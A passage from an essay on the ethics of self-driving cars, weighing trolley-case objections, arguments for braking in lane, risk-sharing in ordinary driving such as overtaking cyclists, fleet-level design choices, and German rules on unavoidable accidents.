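The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a more theoretical reason to expect very few dilemmas. As Keeling reports it, a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the crash, while a car going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit. This is plausible for most crashes, but at some speeds a car may still be able to steer but not stop. Keeling gives the example of a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve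 and hit the side of the bridge.

A self-driving car facing a moral dilemma could not reliably predict the outcome of each choice. In 2016, Nyholm and Smids made this one of their main objections to the comparison with trolley cases in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. A small change in speed or angle can decide whether a pedestrian is bruised or killed, and the pedestrian may jump out of the way. They also pointed out that the person at the trolley switch decides alone and in seconds, unlike a car's designers. Philosophy teachers usually tell students to ignore legal responsibility in trolley cases, but nobody can ignore it after a real crash.

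Roff adds the objection that many self-driving cars will have no single moment at which they decide who will die. She expects them to use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The car keeps a set of probabilities about its surroundings, such as a 10 per cent chance that a child is behind a parked van. It picks the action with the highest expected reward over the next few moments, observes what happens, updates the probabilities and chooses again.

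To teach such a car to handle trolley cases, engineers would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of them and specify the right answer each time, because the mathematics cannot supply it. Roff thinks engineers still have to make ethical decisions about what to reward the car for and how much of one goal it should give up for another. She thinks the attention to trolley cases distracts people from those decisions.

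### Why braking is usually best

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* that when a self-driving car will hit something whether or not it swerves, and no other vehicle is involved, the car should always brake as hard as it can in a straight line.

Whether self-driving cars can ignore moral dilemmas depends on how tyres grip the road. A rolling tyre grips better than a sliding one, but it starts to slide if the force on it is too great. Braking and steering both add to that force, so a car that swerves must brake less or risk a skid.

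Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its tyres can change its speed or direction by at most 8 metres per second every second. A pedestrian steps out ten metres ahead. If the car uses all its grip to brake, it hits her at about 21 km/h. If it uses 6 of the 8 to steer, only about 5.3 is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles (6² + 5.3² is about 8²). If it then hits a bystander after the same ten metres, its speed is about 34 km/h. The difference matters because a pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with speed. Davnall cites research in which the risk was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30.

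Swerving can also make the car spin, so that it hits something side-on. In another study that Davnall cites, a driver's risk of death at 30 mph was 3 per cent in a frontal impact and 25 per cent in a side impact.

A swerve could still be worth the danger if the people in front of the car had much more to lose than those beside it. Davnall replies that the car could rarely know this. Its sensors view a crowd from the side, so they may miss the people at the back, and they cannot detect how frail someone is under a winter coat. To find out more, every car would have to constantly gather personal data about everyone nearby, which would be a massive invasion of privacy. People may also jump into the path of the swerve.

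These are strong reasons to make braking the default, but they don't show that a car should always brake. Davnall quotes an engineer at Google's X laboratory who said only that the answer is "almost always" to slam on the brakes. If a child runs out beside a wide, empty verge, a short swerve may hurt nobody. Davnall doubts that a car could often have reliable enough information about the ground, but better maps and sensors would make this possible more often. The argument also leaves out the risk that hard braking can cause a crash with the vehicle behind.

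Davnall's conclusion is also partly moral. It depends on the assumptions that the car should reduce risk overall and that it should not swerve towards a criminal to spare an athlete, even if it could tell them apart. The physics of how braking affects the speed of impact does not show that everyone's death matters equally.

### Staying in lane as an accepted default

Braking in lane also has public support, though people will give it up when it is clearly the riskier option. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two online experiments with 1,638 people. In the first, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting her, or brake while swerving and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 per cent, and the chance of hitting the bystander was 50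 per cent or unknown.

When the risk was 20 per cent for the pedestrian and 50 per cent for the bystander, nobody chose to swerve. When both risks were 50 per cent, people still found staying in the lane more acceptable. When the risk to the bystander was unknown, about 70 per cent wanted the car to stay. But when staying was riskier, 66 per cent wanted a self-driving car to swerve and 75 per cent wanted a human driver to swerve, according to Mobility Lab.

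Lab Manager also reports that more than 85 per cent preferred staying when the risks were known. That can hardly be an average over all three risk levels, since only about a third preferred staying at the highest one. People seem to use the default to break ties and when they don't know the risks, and a sizeable minority keep to it even when it is more dangerous.

In the second experiment, people judged the car after learning what had happened. If it had stayed in its lane, their views did not depend on whether it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40 per cent preferred swerving when it had hit no one, but fewer than 20 per cent did when it had hit someone.

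A manufacturer that expects to defend its cars in court has a reason to prefer the action that people judge much the same whether or not a collision follows. But consistent judgments do not make the action right. Swerving was equally reasonable beforehand in both versions, so the people who condemned it only after a collision were probably judging the car's luck. The experiment also assumed that a car can swerve and brake under control, which Davnall denies. If it had included the extra danger of swerving, people might have favoured staying in the lane even more.

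### Keeling's replies

Keeling thinks trolley cases matter even if self-driving cars will never face one. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. Similarly, a trolley case removes most of the detail of a real crash so that we can see whether one feature makes a moral difference.

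Keeling uses the method against Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. If only the amount of harm mattered, a surgeon should kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think that would be very wrong, so something else must matter too. In Keeling's version for cars, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd, or brake and let him hit them. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because causing a death is worse than allowing one.

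The example shows that even braking can be a moral choice. But it is weaker against De Freitas and colleagues, because a main goal need not be the only goal. They could agree that the car should not ram the motorcyclist and still say that engineers will save far more lives by improving how well the car detects people.

Keeling replies to the objection about uncertainty that a car that uses probabilities still needs values, because somebody has to decide what makes one outcome better than another before the car can calculate the expected value of its actions. Trolley cases help with that decision.

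Davnall rejects this division of labour, using an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a sports stadium slightly raises the chance that a worker will die. The city should ask how much to spend on safety, not how many hours of sport are worth a certain death, and the question about safety makes no sense if the death is certain. Keeling is right that the car needs values, but people's judgments about certain deaths may be a poor guide to the values it should apply to small risks.

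Keeling concedes more to his opponents on engineering. Some philosophers have written crash algorithms, such as Derek Leben's, which makes the lowest chance of survival among the people involved as high as possible. Keeling thinks no real car could follow these algorithms, because it will not know everyone's chance of survival and because modern driving software learns from data instead of following such rules. He wants trolley cases to inform a design process in which philosophers and engineers discuss what matters. This position is easier to defend than the one his opponents were attacking, but much less ambitious.

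Himmelreich also argues that the choice is political, because people disagree about morality and have to live with the same cars. Keeling agrees that the public must accept the rules, but doesn't think acceptance is enough, because it would be wrong for cars to favour one race even if most people wanted them to.

Nyholm has since softened his view and now thinks it is "almost impossible" for the comparison with trolley cases not to be useful, since even listing the differences shows what matters in real crashes. By that standard, nearly any comparison would be useful. A designer with a limited budget needs to know whether she would learn more from trolley cases than from crash records, and Nyholm's argument doesn't show that she would.

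### Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

Designers could set trolley cases aside and still have moral choices to make, because a car distributes risk whenever it shares a road. For example, a small change of position within a lane can make a collision less likely for one person and more likely for another (Krügel, 2024, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*). Similarly, a 2014 Google patent describes a car in the middle lane that moves away from a large truck on its left and closer to a small car on its right. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes as a result, without having been asked whether they accept the risk.

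In an invented example, a self-driving car is overtaking a cyclist on a two-way road. If it stays close to her, its chance of hitting her is 1.0 in a million and its chance of hitting an oncoming vehicle is 0.2 in a million. If it moves further out, the first chance falls to 0.6 in a million and the second rises to 0.4. The table shows the expected number of collisions if one manufacturer's cars overtake like this ten million times.

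| Position | Collisions with cyclists | Collisions with oncoming vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Further out | 6 | 4 | 10 |

If the manufacturer wants the fewest collisions, its cars should move out. But if a cyclist dies in 10 per cent of the first kind of collision and someone dies in 25 per cent of the second, staying close leads to 1.5 deaths on average (10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.25) and moving out leads to 1.6. The cars should then stay close if the manufacturer wants the fewest deaths. Krügel's own surveys suggest that people care about both the chance of a collision and how bad it would be, so counting only collisions would not match their preferences.

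The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear. If this takes 20 seconds and removes both risks, ten million waits would prevent the 10 collisions and add up to about 56,000 hours, or 5,600 hours for each collision prevented. Someone has to decide whether that delay is too long. Even if the engineers never discuss it, their software will put the car somewhere on the road, and either 10 cyclists or 6 will probably be hit.

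The table also leaves out who created the danger. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that people who knowingly create a risk should bear more of it than people who are merely in the way. In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering at Sven, who is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not, even though that puts three lives at risk instead of one, because the students' recklessness forced the choice.

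A self-driving car would struggle to apply this principle because it cannot easily tell a reckless student from someone who has fainted. Kauppinen sees this as a reason to restrict the cars where they would mix with many people. By default, he would place the higher risk on the car's user, who chose to put a heavy vehicle on the road, rather than on an innocent outsider.

That default favours moving away from the cyclist, but not decisively, because the people in the oncoming vehicle are outsiders too. They also chose to drive, so they bear some responsibility for the danger of the road, but they did nothing to cause this manoeuvre.

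### Planning for everyone's risk

Engineers have begun to build this kind of choice into the software that plans a car's path. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that most such software accounts only for the risk to the car. But a collision between a car and a cyclist is far more dangerous for the cyclist. A driver may also be unable to predict a self-driving car coming up in her blind spot, although the car's sensors can detect her clearly.

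Risk here means the expected severity of a collision, which the car estimates from each road user's point of view. An "egoistic" planner minimises only the car's own risk, an "altruistic" one minimises only the risk to others, and a "collective" one minimises the average of the two. All three also try to keep the car moving along its route.

The researchers tested the planners in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging lanes and motorways. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent, with equal or lower total risk. The altruistic planner did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger than the collective planner did, but didn't consistently make others much safer.

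In one scenario, the car has to turn left across traffic. The egoistic planner turns in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two planners let the vehicle go first. Giving way delayed the collective planner's cars very little, since they covered only about 1 per cent less distance than the egoistic planner's cars in the junction scenarios.

These results show that the choice between planners changes who is in danger, which is the main claim of the middle view. They are weaker evidence that real roads would be safer, because the other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about what the car would do. They measured success with the same risk estimate that the planners minimised, so any fault in the estimate would affect both the planning and the measured results.

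The collective planner also contains a moral assumption, since it gives equal weight to the risk to the car and the risk to each other road user. Kauppinen would give the outsiders' risk more weight, and a manufacturer that wants to please its customers might give it less. The altruistic planner's poor performance is a reason to avoid the altruistic extreme, but the experiment doesn't show that equal weights are fairest.

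### Learning crash ethics from people's feedback

Another proposal is for the car to learn from people what to do in a crash. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues described a program that takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios and trained the program partly on the judgments of two college-aged people with no training in ethics, who compared pairs of actions and picked the one they considered more ethical.

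The program chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, which the researchers counted as the utilitarian answer, in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When they removed the human feedback and rewarded the program directly, this figure peaked at 90.3 per cent. They concluded that the two people had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the program had faithfully learned human ethics "as humans live it".

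The results don't support that conclusion. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50 per cent. The trained program never swerved left, though it often swerved right. A preference for inaction or self-sacrifice would not explain why it avoided only one side. A more likely cause is that part of the program had been fitted to noise in the feedback, as the researchers' own analysis suggests.

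The test also measures less than it seems to. A utilitarian would count the car's passengers, but the test's correct answers depended only on pedestrians. For the rival "Kantian" program, the correct answer was always to stay on course, so it could score perfectly without considering the scenario. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and use the test only to check that their training works. They also acknowledge that two people cannot represent the public.

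The program's most serious problem in a real car is that it cannot brake. Mbrice and colleagues leave braking out because it would not prevent the collision, but it would still lower the speed of impact, which is Davnall's whole argument for it. If the program took over just before a collision and steered without braking, it could kill someone who would otherwise have had a broken leg. Designers should not use it in its present form. Feedback from a large and varied group about ordinary driving, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, would be more useful, because that choice comes up every day.

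### Choosing for a whole fleet

When designers decide how a self-driving car should overtake a cyclist, they decide for every car that runs the software, whereas a human driver decides only for that one occasion. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this difference can change which decision is right. She imagines a computer that can send a rescue team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody.

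On average, the second option saves 1.5 people. Thoma still thinks a person who faced this choice once could reasonably pick the first, to be sure of saving someone. But if a designer must settle 100 such choices at once, always picking the first option saves exactly 100 people. The second would save 150 on average, with a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the first option then looks unreasonable, because it would almost certainly save fewer people.

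So a designer who copies the caution of good individual drivers may get a worse result across the fleet, while one who aims for the best total result will build cars that take gambles a decent person might refuse. Thoma thinks neither approach is obviously right and that the choice may depend on the setting. The problem also affects Keeling's reply about uncertainty, since a car that maximises expected value is risk-neutral. Whether it should be is another moral question, which trolley cases cannot help answer because they contain no risk.

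The fleet view also weakens one objection to trolley cases. No one can predict whether a single car will hit the cyclist it is overtaking, but the manufacturer can predict the fleet's total fairly well. If the invented figures are accurate and the fleet overtakes a billion cyclists, it will hit about 1,000 of them from the closer position or about 600 from the further one, and chance will usually change either number by only a few dozen. The designer doesn't know who will be hit, but choosing whether the fleet hits 1,000 cyclists and 200 oncoming vehicles or 600 cyclists and 400 oncoming vehicles is otherwise much closer to a trolley case than anything that happens in one of her cars.

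Thoma's calculation assumes that the 100 rescues are independent, so that good and bad luck even out. But cars that run the same software make the same mistakes. Suppose the 50 per cent figure reflects doubt about whether the computer's map of the second area is right, and the same map covers all 100 cases. Always picking the second accident would then save either 300 people or nobody, with equal chances, and repeating the choice would not reduce the risk. A designer could reasonably be cautious about that gamble.

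A moral mistake in the cars' design, like an error in their map, affects every car that shares it. Suppose a designer is 70 per cent sure that a car should put its own passenger at risk before an outsider, and the answer will determine what happens in 1,000 crashes. If 1,000 drivers decided separately, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, between 250 and 350 of them would almost certainly be wrong. The designer's cars have the same expected number of errors, 300, but there is a 70 per cent chance that none of them will be wrong and a 30 per cent chance that all 1,000 will.

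If a designer is overconfident, a definite verdict is more dangerous in a fleet than in a single driver, because every car acts on it. She could make a mistake less serious by choosing a compromise that no plausible view strongly condemns, such as passing cyclists slowly and at a moderate distance. Giving different cars different ethics would spread the risk of error, but some cars would then protect pedestrians less than others for no good reason.

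The fleet view also has a practical benefit. Thoma notes that a designer can ask which driving style is safest when many of the cars meet, whereas a single driver has to take everyone else's behaviour as given. This point is the best part of Della Foresta's case of the two networked cars.

### What German law settles

Germany already has rules on some of these questions. The government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 in 2017. In 2021, parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas. The amended act requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of the different interests and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

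| Choice | Ethics commission, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A person or a dog | Protect the person | Protect the person |
| A child or an old man | Age must not count | Age must not count |
| One person or five | No trading of victims against each other, but a general aim of fewer injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule |
| The passenger or a bystander | People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't | No explicit rule |
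| How far to keep from a cyclist | Prevent accidents as far as practicable | Prevent and reduce harm, with no rule for sharing it out |

The first two choices are settled, but the second rule can lead to more expected deaths. Suppose a car must hit either a woman of 20, who would have a 10 per cent chance of dying, or a woman of 80, who would have a 30 per cent chance. A car that minimised expected deaths would steer towards the younger woman, and Della Foresta's impartial consequentialism seems to require this. German law forbids it if the only reason is her age. The law also differs from public opinion, since people in the Moral Machine survey strongly preferred to spare the young. Davnall agrees with the commission and thinks ranking people this way would make their right to life depend on other values.

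It is less clear what counts as a personal characteristic. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet, steering towards the one with the helmet would probably do less harm. A helmet is equipment, so the act might not forbid the car from taking it into account. But self-driving cars would then be more likely to hit a rider because he had taken care to protect himself.

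The choice between one person and five is the classic trolley case, and German law comes closest to leaving it unresolved. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that real dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to standardise the answer, or to program one that is beyond ethical dispute. That conclusion is reasonable for a commission, but manufacturers still have to ship software that does something in these situations, and braking in a straight line is the easiest choice to defend.

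The rules offer even less guidance in the cyclist case. No accident is unavoidable yet, so the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics does not clearly apply, and "reduce harm" could mean fewer collisions or fewer deaths. A manufacturer could defend either position in the lane under German law, though the choice would affect who is injured.
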